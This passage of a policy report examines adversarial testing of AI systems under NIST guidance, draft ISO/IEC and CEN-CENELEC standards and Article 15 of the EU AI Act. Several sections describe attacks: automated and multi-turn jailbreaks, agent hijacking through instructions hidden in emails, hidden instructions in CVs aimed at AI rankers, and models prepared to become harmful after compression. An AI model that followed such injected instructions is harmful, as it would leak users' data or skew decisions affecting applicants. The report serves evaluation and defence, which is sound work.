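Other cases in the report include both disguises and a more technical attack. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. US prosecutors say a man later got past it with wigs as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Researchers evaded Proofpoint's email protection system by training a stand-in model and using what they learned to attack the real one. That was a demonstration rather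 than a crime, but it shows that a more technical attack can work against a commercial product.

A tester can adapt an attack to a phishing detector by changing what the attack searches over. For example, the tester might try all 500 combinations of 10 ways of cropping each page, 10 masks and 5 levels of blur, and count the attack as a success if any combination gets the page through. This is still an attack-based test, because it looks for the worst case instead of the average. The tester should separately record how often the system is uncertain, since a human then gets a chance to catch the page. PGD is still worth running, but a good PGD result alone isn't enough to show that the detector will stop phishing.

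### Testing generative AI

Vassilev and colleagues say that evaluations of models that write text or carry out tasks can include automated assessments, expert red teaming and bug bounties, in which a company pays outsiders who find weaknesses. The three complement each other. Automated tests can run thousands of prompts every time a model changes. Experts can study one system closely and invent new approaches, and a bug bounty attracts people with ideas the developer and experts didn't have.

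Automated tests can go beyond a fixed list of prompts. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method in which an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers, and a third model judges whether the answer is harmful. The attacker model then uses that judgement to improve its prompt. The method needs only query access to the target, and nobody has to refine the prompts by hand. A method called Crescendo spreads the attack over several turns, starting with harmless-looking questions, so a test that sends each prompt in a separate conversation would miss it.

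The judge in this arrangement is a test oracle, so its mistakes change the measured success rate. If 500 of 1,000 answers are harmful but the judge detects only 80% of harmful answers, the measured rate is 40% instead of 50%. An attacker model that searches for answers the judge labels harmful may also find harmless answers that the judge mislabels, which raises the measured rate. A person should therefore check a sample of the answers labelled harmful and a sample of those labelled harmless.

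Vassilev and colleagues also list public benchmarks, such as HarmBench and JailbreakBench for jailbreaks, and two open-source tools for finding vulnerabilities, Garak and PyRIT. As with ETSI's database of stored adversarial examples, a failure is informative, but a pass may mean only that the developer prepared for those prompts.

They acknowledge that evaluations using any of these methods may underestimate what is possible for "actors with more time, resourcing, or luck". Luck matters because language models can give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a jailbreak has a 1% chance of working each time. A tester who tries it 10 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no success. An attacker who tries it 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, provided the attempts are independent and nobody blocks the account.

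Vassilev and colleagues also warn that a test result may no longer hold if someone develops a new attack or the developer improves the model's capabilities, and they suggest continuing to evaluate after deployment. Results can also depend on which version of the model is tested. Research cited in the report shows that an attacker can prepare a language model that looks harmless at full numerical precision but becomes harmful after compression.

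Vassilev and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance at all of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without removing it therefore leaves the model open to attack. Testing is still useful because the prompt may be extremely hard to find, and they argue that testing can close off enough routes to put an attack beyond most people's effort or ability. But they advise organisations that rely on models in high-stakes settings to consider measures beyond testing. One such measure is to design the system on the assumption that the model will sometimes do what an attacker wants, and to limit what the model can access.

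### Hijacking AI agents

NIST has also run its own attacks. In January 2025 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), previously the US AI Safety Institute, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical blog post about agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user.

Agent hijacking is prompt injection against an agent. For example, an email the agent is summarising might contain an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger. CAISI lists stealing sensitive data and running malicious code among the possible harms.

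For this research, NIST created *AgentDojo-Inspect* by extending AgentDojo, a testing framework from researchers at ETH Zurich. It has made the code public, so other testers can run the same evaluations and add their own attacks.

The attacks' average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the institute repeated them, according to Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers. The model, tasks and attacks were presumably the same, so the increase came from giving the attacker more chances.

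The size of the increase also indicates whether the risk was even across tasks. If every task had the same 57% chance of a hijacking and each attempt were independent, at least one hijacking would succeed in 82% of cases within two attempts and in 98.5% within five. An average of 80% after more than two attempts would therefore mean that the risk was uneven. Some attacks probably worked almost every time and others almost never. An operator would want to know which attacks are in each group, and a single average doesn't show this.

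An attacker could realistically repeat this kind of attack, because sending ten emails takes little more effort than sending one. Repetition is less realistic if the first failed attempt alerts somebody. A tester should therefore report the success rates for a single attempt and for a stated number of attempts, and let the operator judge which figure fits the system. The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 neither requires nor recommends this, although the two figures here could easily fall on different sides of a threshold.

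The success rate also leaves out how much damage each hijacking would cause. A hijacking that makes an agent add a pointless calendar entry counts the same as one that makes it send out a customer database. Vassilev and colleagues define risk by the severity of the outcome as well as the extent of the threat, so a tester should at least report the most serious outcomes separately.

About a year later, CAISI reported that its evaluation had found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek more vulnerable than leading US models. Such a comparison needs no pass mark, but the result still depends on the attacks, because a model may look safer than it is if testers developed their attacks on a different one.

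### Further guidance, but no pass mark

NIST has several other projects that bear on testing. At a workshop in January 2026, NIST (2026) listed Dioptra, its test platform for AI models, alongside its work on adversarial machine learning and a set of "control overlays" that adapt general security controls to AI. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, organises guidance on AI under the outcomes of its existing Cybersecurity Framework. These documents can help an organisation decide who should test a system and what to do with the findings, but they do not set out a test method with a fixed attack and budget.

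The AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's general guide to AI risk, has a similar role. GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats* presents it as a way to map, measure and manage the threats in the adversarial machine learning report. An attack-based test would be one of the measurements, and whether its result is acceptable is a separate decision.

Vassilev and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation on how much risk an organisation should tolerate, because this depends on the application. That is reasonable, since an attack that succeeds on 5% of pictures may not matter to the owner of an app that sorts holiday photos but probably would to a border agency. A supplier can therefore follow all of NIST's advice, measure a robust accuracy of 10% and still not have failed anything. The requirement to do better has to come from a customer, a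 regulator or the supplier's own policy.

Kelley (2026) reported in July, in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, that NIST's new programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Secret data make memorised answers less likely, but they can't replace an attack designed for a particular defence. A grade is also not a legal requirement.

NIST increasingly treats AI security as work that must continue after release. In January 2026, it requested information on securing AI agents and mentioned measures such as giving an agent only the access it needs (Federal Register, 2026). In June, it announced a mathematical proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning about the limits of mathematics to AI (NIST, 2026). NIST says the proof supports a security model based on continuous monitoring and updating. This is consistent with the 2025 report's warning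 that an evaluation holds for one moment, and gives another reason not to treat a pre-release test as final.

In 2025, NIST said it planned to update the report annually. On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the new edition, SP 2400-102 E2026, which is open for comments until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agents and adds a separate index for them. Its summary replaces "AI" with "SI", short for Super Intelligence, throughout. The summary is otherwise almost the same as the 2025 one, so the new term doesn't seem to limit the report to systems that are more intelligent than people.

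In early December 2026, the March 2025 edition was still the latest final version. A supplier or customer citing NIST on adaptive attacks should use that edition's full number, AI 100-2e2025, because the wording may change when NIST completes the next edition.

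## What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law, unlike the guidance and standards of ISO/IEC, ETSI and NIST. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers have to deal with, but does not specify an attack method, a perturbation budget or a pass mark. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Nobody has to comply with Article 15 before December 2027.

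### Which systems are high-risk

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines high-risk systems mainly through two annexes. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I lists EU product laws, including the one on medical devices. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party assessment.

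Two examples from earlier sections, the road-sign classifier in a car and ETSI's fraud detector, fall outside Article 15. Article 15 does not apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, which includes cars, so the classifier would have to meet vehicle law instead. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, moved machinery into Section B and states that the laws for Section B products will eventually include requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15. The fraud detector is excluded because the entry on credit scoring in Annex III makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud.

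Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems, which include tools that rank job applications and software that identifies people in recorded camera footage. Both have obvious attackers, such as an applicant who hides instructions to a language model in a CV, or a wanted person who tries to fool a face recognition system with a disguise.

### Paragraphs 1 to 4: accuracy, benchmarks and faults

Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle.

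Article 8 requires providers to take into account the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so what counts as "appropriate" depends on both. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) defines "state of the art", for the purposes of the European standards, as what people in the field accept as good practice. The state of the art need not include research that is still experimental. Adaptive attacks probably qualify, since researchers have used them for years and NIST recommends them, but attack algorithms that AI agents write may not qualify yet.

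The word also allows trade-offs. Adversarial training usually makes a model less accurate on unaltered pictures, so a provider that maximised resistance to attack could end up with too little accuracy. Article 15 does not specify how to balance the two.

The requirement to perform "consistently" raises a problem particular to attacks. A model's measured robust accuracy can fall from 62% to 32% because someone has published a better attack, even though the model hasn't changed. The model has arguably performed consistently, but at a lower level than the provider thought. The provider also has to show that the level of robustness is appropriate, and the old figure no longer supports that.

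Paragraph 2 requires the Commission, rather than providers, to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, together with organisations such as metrology authorities. It mentions accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but not cybersecurity. Since the Act treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity matter, it is unclear whether these benchmarks have to include attack-based tests, although the phrase about other metrics is broad enough to allow them.

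Paragraph 3 requires the provider's instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Article 13 requires them to also state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity "against which the high-risk AI system has been tested and validated", so it is not enough for a provider to report only accuracy on ordinary inputs.

For robustness, paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. For camera software, these might include a failing sensor or a dirty lens. The paragraph suggests backups and fail-safe plans. Providers of systems that keep learning after release must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later decisions.

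Faults and attacks need different tests. If one of two cameras breaks, the other can take over, but an altered picture that fools the main classifier may well fool a backup classifier too, because adversarial examples often transfer between models.

The European Commission's *Article 15* page puts a plain-language summary above the legal text, and the summary's wording is weaker in places. For example, the summary says systems "should be resilient" to faults, while paragraph 4 says they "shall be as resilient as possible". The page states that its summaries are not legally binding, so anyone quoting Article 15 should use the numbered paragraphs.

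### Paragraph 5: adversarial examples

Under paragraph 5, systems have to be resilient when "unauthorised third parties" exploit weaknesses to change how a system is used, what it outputs or how well it performs. The technical solutions have to suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they have to include measures against:

- data poisoning, in which someone manipulates the training data
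- model poisoning, in which someone manipulates pre-trained components that the developer builds on
- adversarial examples or model evasion, described as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake"
- confidentiality attacks, such as attempts to extract training data
- model flaws.

Paragraph 5 describes adversarial examples without limiting the size of the change to the input, so the description covers wigs, stickers and cropped logos as well as tiny changes to pixels. It also covers an instruction hidden in a CV, although the paragraph does not mention prompt injection. It excludes a foggy picture, because nobody designed the fog to fool the model.

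The more natural reading of "unauthorised" third party includes a job applicant who manipulates the ranking, because the applicant has permission only to submit a CV. A provider might object that the employer authorised the applicant by inviting the application, but that reading would exclude many realistic attacks.

The phrase "where appropriate" gives providers some discretion. A provider might reasonably do little about adversarial examples if nobody outside the company can send inputs to its system, but the provider of the recruitment tool could hardly justify ignoring them.

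Paragraph 5 calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. A provider can therefore rely partly on rejecting suspicious inputs or sending them to a person, as the phishing detector in NIST's report did with pages it could not classify. Testing the classifier alone would not show whether the whole system is resilient.

### Robustness in ISO/IEC, cybersecurity in the Act

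The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 treats resistance to adversarial examples as a type of robustness. The Act puts it under cybersecurity in paragraph 5 and uses "robustness" in paragraph 4 for resistance to faults and errors. If a tester measures a 3-point performance drop in fog and a 37-point drop under a PGD attack, both figures belong in an ISO/IEC robustness assessment. Under the Act, the fog result is evidence for paragraph 4 and the PGD result is evidence for paragraph 5.

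The recitals, which explain the law but do not impose duties, mostly support this division. Recital 76, as reproduced on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives adversarial attacks and data poisoning as examples of cyberattacks. Recital 27 fits the division less well, because its ethical principles for AI include resilience against attempts to alter a system's use under "technical robustness and safety". The structure of Article 15 is a better guide than recital 27 because, as *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes, the Act turns only some of these principles into binding requirements for high-risk systems.

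Article 15 treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity matter, and this classification has legal consequences. The Digital Omnibus added a paragraph to Article 42 for AI systems that also come under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of products with digital elements. If such a system meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law, it counts as complying with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, but not automatically with the robustness requirements.

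Manufacturers that use this route still have to deal with adversarial examples, because one condition in Article 12(1) is that their declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. A conventional security assessment that covered passwords and software updates but not the model's response to altered inputs should not be enough.

### Does the Act require an attack-based test?

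Article 15 requires resilience but does not mention adversarial testing. Article 55 requires such testing for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are the most capable models, such as those behind leading chatbots. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing".

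Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The tests must ensure that the systems comply with all the requirements in the same section of the Act, which includes Article 15. This weakens any argument that the legislators, who plainly knew how to require adversarial testing, left it out of Article 15 on purpose.

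The Act does not expressly require attack-based tests, but it can be interpreted as requiring them in practice. This is probably the case for most systems exposed to manipulated inputs, because there seems to be no other way to test their compliance with paragraph 5. For a small model, the provider might be able to use formal verification instead.

Article 9 also has a practical advantage over the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3. Its phrase "prior defined" seems to rule out choosing the threshold once the result is known, while the draft lets an organisation set some thresholds after a baseline evaluation. "Probabilistic" suggests that providers should also account for chance, although Article 9 does not explain the term. If the threshold is 60%, for example, a measured robust accuracy of 62% on 1,000 pictures would be too close for a careful provider to declare a pass.

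Articles 15 and 55 also concern different failures. Adversarial testing under Article 55 is meant to identify and reduce systemic risks, so a tester might check whether a jailbreak gets a model to help build a weapon. A company that uses the same model to rank job applications still has to find out whether hidden text in a CV changes the ranking. The model provider's tests may not have covered this.

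### What the Commission has asked for

EU product laws have left technical details to standards for decades. The European Ombudsman traces this to the "New Approach" of 1985, which limited legislation to essential requirements. For the AI Act, the Commission sent CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it on 23 June 2025. CEN and CENELEC (2025) call the new request (M/613) an amendment to the first (M/593), but legally the 2025 decision repeals the 2023 one.

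The current request covers ten areas. These are the parts closest to attack-based testing:

| Area | What the standards have to cover | Further instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Article 15(3) | Providers have to select, declare and reliably measure suitable metrics |
| Robustness | All elements of Article 15(4) | None specific to robustness |
| Cybersecurity | All elements of Article 15(5) | Take account of the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements |

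Attack-based tests therefore belong in the cybersecurity standards. A provider that applied only a robustness standard could not rely on it for adversarial examples unless it also covered paragraph 5.

The request does not name any attacks, but its general rules require the standards to include, where applicable, testing procedures, "objectively verifiable criteria" and practical ways to assess compliance. The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 lets testers use FGSM or PGD, which would be hard to reconcile with this requirement because the same network can pass with one and fail with the other. The request also allows specifications based on a process, so a standard could set out how to choose and justify an attack instead of fixing one attack and one pass mark for every system.

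The Commission accepts an ISO/IEC text as the basis for a European standard only if it is compatible with the Act's definitions, aims and requirements. CEN and CENELEC also cannot claim that a clause covers a legal requirement if the clause only refers the reader to another standard that addresses it. A reference to ISO/IEC 24029-3 alone would therefore not settle how to test for adversarial examples.

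The request is addressed only to CEN and CENELEC, but it requires them to take ETSI's work into account where appropriate, including on testing and validation. ETSI's catalogue of attacks could therefore influence the harmonised standards, though it has no legal effect of its own.

The deadline was 31 August 2025, less than ten weeks after the Commission adopted the decision. CEN and CENELEC missed it, and in October 2025 they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work. The request expires on 28 February 2027 unless the Commission extends it.

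### Presumption of conformity and the fallback

Once CEN and CENELEC have adopted a standard, the Commission checks whether it satisfies the requirements it is meant to cover. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Under Article 40, a system that conforms to the standard then has a presumption of conformity, but only for the requirements that the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that an annex to each standard will match its clauses to the Act's requirements. A provider should read this annex first. If the annex leaves out adversarial examples, conforming to the standard creates no presumption about them.

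An authority can challenge a presumption of conformity. Suppose a system passes the attack that a cited standard prescribes, but a researcher then breaks it with a different attack. The provider can still point to the presumption, but the authority can use the new evidence to argue that the system does not meet Article 15.

According to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, the Commission may adopt common specifications, which are technical requirements it sets itself, as a fallback when standards are missing. It can do this if, for example, it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have not delivered it on time. There must also be no suitable standard cited in the Official Journal and none expected within a reasonable period.

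The missed August 2025 deadline appears to meet the condition about late delivery. While CEN and CENELEC are working on drafts, it is debatable whether a citation is still likely "within a reasonable period".

Common specifications also create a presumption of conformity, but unlike with a standard, a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the Commission specified a test with AutoAttack, for instance, a provider would need a convincing explanation for using FGSM instead.

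### Who checks the result

Article 43 often lets providers assess themselves. Otherwise, they are assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for this work.

| Type of system | Standards or common specifications applied in full | Not available, or not applied in full |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1) | Provider chooses between self-assessment and a notified body | Notified body |
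| Other uses in Annex III | Self-assessment | Self-assessment |
| Products in Section A of Annex I | Procedure in the product law, which may allow self-assessment | Procedure in the product law, but without any self-assessment option that depends on standards |

The provider of the recruitment tool can therefore choose the attack, run it, judge the result and put the system on the market without an outside check. This conflict of interest gives the provider a reason to choose a weak attack. The provider must keep technical documentation, which market surveillance authorities can request later. A provider that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies.

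Under Annex VII, a notified body can ask the provider for more evidence or further tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. But it can access the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after other reasonable ways of checking conformity have proved insufficient.

That restriction matters because FGSM and PGD need the model's gradients. A notified body without the parameters could run Square Attack, attack a stand-in model, or ask the provider to run a full-knowledge attack and supply the results, though it might find those results hard to verify independently. A provider that offered access from the start would make its evidence much more convincing.

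### When the duties apply

Most high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would have linked the start to the availability of standards and other support, with final dates in December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the Council dropped the link and made the final dates the fixed start dates. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

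| Duty | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55, general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged, already applies |
| Article 15, uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 15, products in Section A of Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The explicit duty to carry out adversarial testing therefore already applies to the most capable general-purpose models, while Article 15 will not apply to the recruitment tool for almost another year. The new dates are fixed, so Article 15 will take effect on those dates even if no harmonised standard is ready.

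The high-risk rules apply to a system placed on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

This exemption could discourage providers from improving older systems. For example, researchers might find a strong attack on an older system in 2028, and the provider might be able to fix the weakness only by retraining the model and adding a new detector. If the fix counts as a significant change in design, the improved system has to meet all the high-risk requirements, from which the vulnerable version was exempt. The amending regulation does not explain how to treat such security fixes.

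### What to show without a harmonised standard

Article 15 applies even when there is no standard, so the provider has to show directly that the system meets the requirements. Annex IV requires a provider that has not applied harmonised standards to describe in detail, in its technical documentation, the solutions it adopted and to list any other standards and technical specifications it used. The documentation also has to include the metrics, information about the test data, the cybersecurity measures, test logs and all test reports, signed and dated.

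Annex IV's requirement to include "all test reports" helps prevent selective reporting. A provider that ran FGSM, PGD and Square Attack should not be able to file only the least damaging result. However, the reports will not cover attacks the provider never tried, and Annex IV does not specifically require them to state ε, the number of steps or the attacker's knowledge.

A convincing file for the software that identifies people in recorded footage would begin with the threat model. A wanted person can wear patterned glasses but usually can't edit the camera's files, while someone with access to the archive can. The provider would then explain which attacks represent each threat, how it adapted them to the system's defences, what thresholds it set beforehand and why it stopped searching. Citing ETSI's catalogue and NIST's report would help to show that the provider followed accepted practice,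 although neither creates a presumption of conformity.

This provider would also need a notified body, because the system is biometric and no standard is available. The provider of the recruitment tool would prepare the same kind of evidence but assess it without a notified body. Small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies may use a simplified form for the documentation, but the Act requires the same level of protection from their systems.

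## What the European standards still have to settle

The harmonised standards for Article 15 of the AI Act are unfinished. JTC 21, the European committee writing them, has a draft cybersecurity standard that includes adversarial testing, but the committee only began a separate project on robustness in August 2026. For now, providers have to make most of the decisions about attack-based testing themselves.

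### Three projects for one article

At the start of 2026, JTC 21 planned to cover accuracy and robustness together in the draft European Standard prEN 18229-2, the second part of its "AI trustworthiness framework". The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported in February 2026 that the working group had a final version and was about to send it to the Commission.

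JTC 21 has since divided the framework into five parts, on logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, Part 4 covers only accuracy. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page for Part 5, on robustness, gives the project's start date as 4 August 2026 and lists no draft.

| Part of Article 15 | JTC 21 project | Latest known stage |
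|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Separate project with a stated scope |
| Robustness to errors and faults | EN 18229-5 | Begun on 4 August 2026, no draft listed |
| Cybersecurity, including adversarial examples | prEN 18282 | Public enquiry began on 7 May 2026 |

The new numbering is easy to get wrong. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists Part 2 as "Transparency". But DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page for Part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above an abstract about transparency. The Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA, also uses the old title in its robustness guide, so a provider that follows the reference will probably find a draft about transparency.

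All this work is late. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) catalogue entry shows that prEN 18282 went out for enquiry, the stage at which national members comment and vote, more than eight months after its due date of 27 August 2025. The logging part was over 15 months late, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) entry. CEN and CENELEC had warned the European Commission of significant delays as early as September 2024. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that Commission officials later blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise.

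One standard for high-risk AI, EN 18286 on quality management, has been harmonised. It failed its enquiry vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC still adopted it on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports that the Commission announced the standard's citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, which made it the first harmonised standard for high-risk AI. A provider that meets EN 18286 gains a presumption of conformity for its quality management, but not for Article 15.

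EN 18286 reached the Official Journal about eight and a half months after its enquiry ended. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists 15 July 2026 as the end of the German comment period for prEN 18282. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would be cited in the Official Journal around the end of March 2027, eight months before Article 15 starts to apply to the uses in Annex III. This estimate is weak because it rests on one example, and a failed vote or a negative assessment by the Commission could add months.

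The robustness standard is much further behind. DIN lists September 2025 as the start of the current Part 2 project and January 2027 as the date of its draft, 16 months later. If Part 5 takes as long, its draft will appear in December 2027, just as the duties begin. It could be faster, because JTC 21 has already written text for the combined part. But the Commission's request for these standards expires in February 2027, so the robustness standard will probably need an extension.

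To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote that normally follows a positive enquiry vote on a draft and leave the comments for the next version. If a national body votes yes to prEN 18282 but points out that its rules would let a provider pass with a weak attack, the first edition could still be published with that weakness.

Outsiders have little chance to catch such problems. ETUC notes that all ongoing projects are confidential, and DIN charges at least €149.80 for the enquiry draft of prEN 18282. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more transparent.

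### What the cybersecurity draft covers

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the enquiry draft of prEN 18282, follows Article 15(5) closely. For each threat in that paragraph, including adversarial attacks and data poisoning, it has separate headings on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which the Act does not name.

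Clause 11, "Verification and testing requirements", has a section on adversarial testing. Its headings cover identifying relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red teaming, and acceptance criteria. The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 has only two optional sentences on measuring adversarial robustness.

The free sample of prEN 18282 ends in the definitions section, but the headings strongly suggest that providers will have to run attack-based tests, at least when they have identified adversarial attacks as a relevant threat. The standard is unlikely to include a detailed test procedure. The section on adversarial testing starts on page 37 and ends on page 38, and the acceptance criteria share page 39 with the sections on model exploitation and red teaming and the start of the documentation clause. That is enough space for a rule on how to set a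 threshold, but not for attack settings and pass marks for every type of system.

According to its scope, the draft will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is adequate. But its introduction lets a provider replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation. That is sensible for formal verification, which is often impossible for a large network. It would be a serious loophole if a provider could use the same argument to avoid an adaptive attack because nobody on its staff knew how to design one.

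CEN-CENELEC's draft definition of an adversarial example may also be too narrow. It covers only inputs with a "small perturbation", while the Act covers any input designed to cause a mistake. A wig or a large poster might not count as a small perturbation. The draft's definition of model evasion has no size limit, and its section on countermeasures covers both adversarial examples and model evasion, so a provider should not treat the narrower definition as permission to test only invisible pixel changes.

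### Why the ISO/IEC texts do not fill the gap

JTC 21 has adopted the overview in ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, but only as a technical report. The draft of prEN 18282 has no normative references, so no other document, including any part of ISO/IEC 24029, forms part of its requirements. The draft may still mention the series in its bibliography or its annex of related standards.

The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 does not seem to be entering the European framework either. In February 2026, ETUC described ISO/IEC 24970, on logging, as a parallel international and European project that could support part of the Act if the Commission approved it. International standards can therefore become harmonised ones, but ETUC listed 24029-3 only among the international committee's own projects, and JTC 21 had not started that process for it.

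A policy brief from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, covers the role of standards in defining how high-risk systems can meet the Act's requirements in practice. The JRC wants standards that address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights and are specific enough to apply to an individual AI system. Much of the existing international work instead covers how an organisation manages risks to its own objectives.

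JTC 21 has proposed ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, for European adoption, but does not intend it to be harmonised under the EU AI Act. It wrote EN 18286 instead to cover the Act's requirements on health, safety and fundamental rights.

The 24029 series has a related weakness, although it does concern individual systems. ISO/IEC tells organisations to base their thresholds on the task, the use case and good practice. A company could follow this advice and still choose a threshold that protects its sales more than the people its system affects, whereas the Act ties the choice to the system's intended purpose and the risks for people.

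*Lost in Vagueness* criticises the planned European standards more broadly, arguing that a system's robustness depends on which aspects of performance should stay stable, which perturbations the system has to withstand, and where it operates. The Commission recognises in its request that providers need at least a range of technical options to choose from, but the planned standards apply to every sector and do not yet go into that much detail. The paper appeared in November 2025, before the enquiry draft of prEN 18282, which does have a separate section on adversarial testing.

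### Nine decisions behind one test result

Someone has to make nine decisions before an attack-based test gives a meaningful result. This table shows how much guidance the existing documents give on each decision. The TR 24029-1 column covers its general and statistical clauses, and the ETSI column combines the testing report TR 104 066 with the European Standard EN 304 223.

| Decision | TR 24029-1 | Draft 24029-3 | ETSI | NIST | What a provider or assessor needs |
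|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Not covered | List of robustness risks required, nothing on attacker knowledge | Threat analysis required, attacks sorted by knowledge | Detailed classes of attacker goals, capabilities and knowledge | A list of realistic attackers and what each can see and change |
| Allowed perturbation | No limit | "Fixed maximum", no value or distance | ε explained, no value required | No value | A distance and ε, or a list of physical changes, with reasons |
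| Choice of attack | None recommended | FGSM and PGD as options | 19 attacks, no minimum set | Many described, none required | A minimum set and a reason for each addition or omission |
| Effort | Not covered | Not covered | Stop at a robustness goal | "Strong" attacks, not defined | Steps, restarts, queries, expert time and a stopping rule |
| Adaptation to defences | Not covered | Not covered | Independent testers recommended | Adaptive attacks recommended | An attack by someone who has studied the defence |
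| Metric | Performance drop and many others | Performance drop, failure rate or probability of violation | Pass or fail for each case, distance to an error | Robustness and accuracy together | One main metric, chosen in advance, with its uncertainty |
| Threshold | "Sufficiently low" drop | Required before the assessment, no value | Goal set before testing, no value | Left to the organisation | A number that follows from the possible harm |
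| Reporting | Written test protocol | Threshold, its justification and data tools | Sharing findings recommended | Comparable results encouraged | Enough detail for someone else to repeat the test |
| Retesting | No schedule | Regular, based on risk | Recommended after major updates | Continued evaluation suggested | A new test when the model, its setting or known attacks change |

The documents give the most guidance on the threat model and the least on how much effort to put into attacks and how to adapt them to the system being tested. This is unfortunate, because the easiest way for a developer to get a good result is to put little effort into the attacks.

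prEN 18282 may fill several of these gaps. Its contents page has headings for the attacker's knowledge, the relevant attacks, acceptance criteria, documentation of tests, and the events in a system's life that trigger a new one. No heading mentions effort or adaptation to defences. The section on designing and running tests could deal with both, and JTC 21 should make sure that it does.

### A stopped car in a tunnel

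Annex III of the AI Act covers safety components used in managing road traffic. An example would be software that monitors a tunnel's cameras for stopped vehicles, closes the lane when it detects one, and alerts an operator. If the software misses a vehicle, another driver may crash into it. The provider can assess this system without a notified body, so the provider decides what to do where the documents leave gaps.

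The provider first has to list who might attack the system. Someone could fix a printed pattern to a vehicle so that the software does not recognise it. A prankster could hang up a picture of a car so that the software detects a vehicle and the lane is closed. An intruder in the video network could alter the images directly. A lorry whose ordinary paintwork happens to cause an error belongs in the robustness assessment, along with smoke and headlight glare, because it is not an attack. NIST's categories would help the provider draw up the list, but they do not settle how many of these attackers it has to take seriously.

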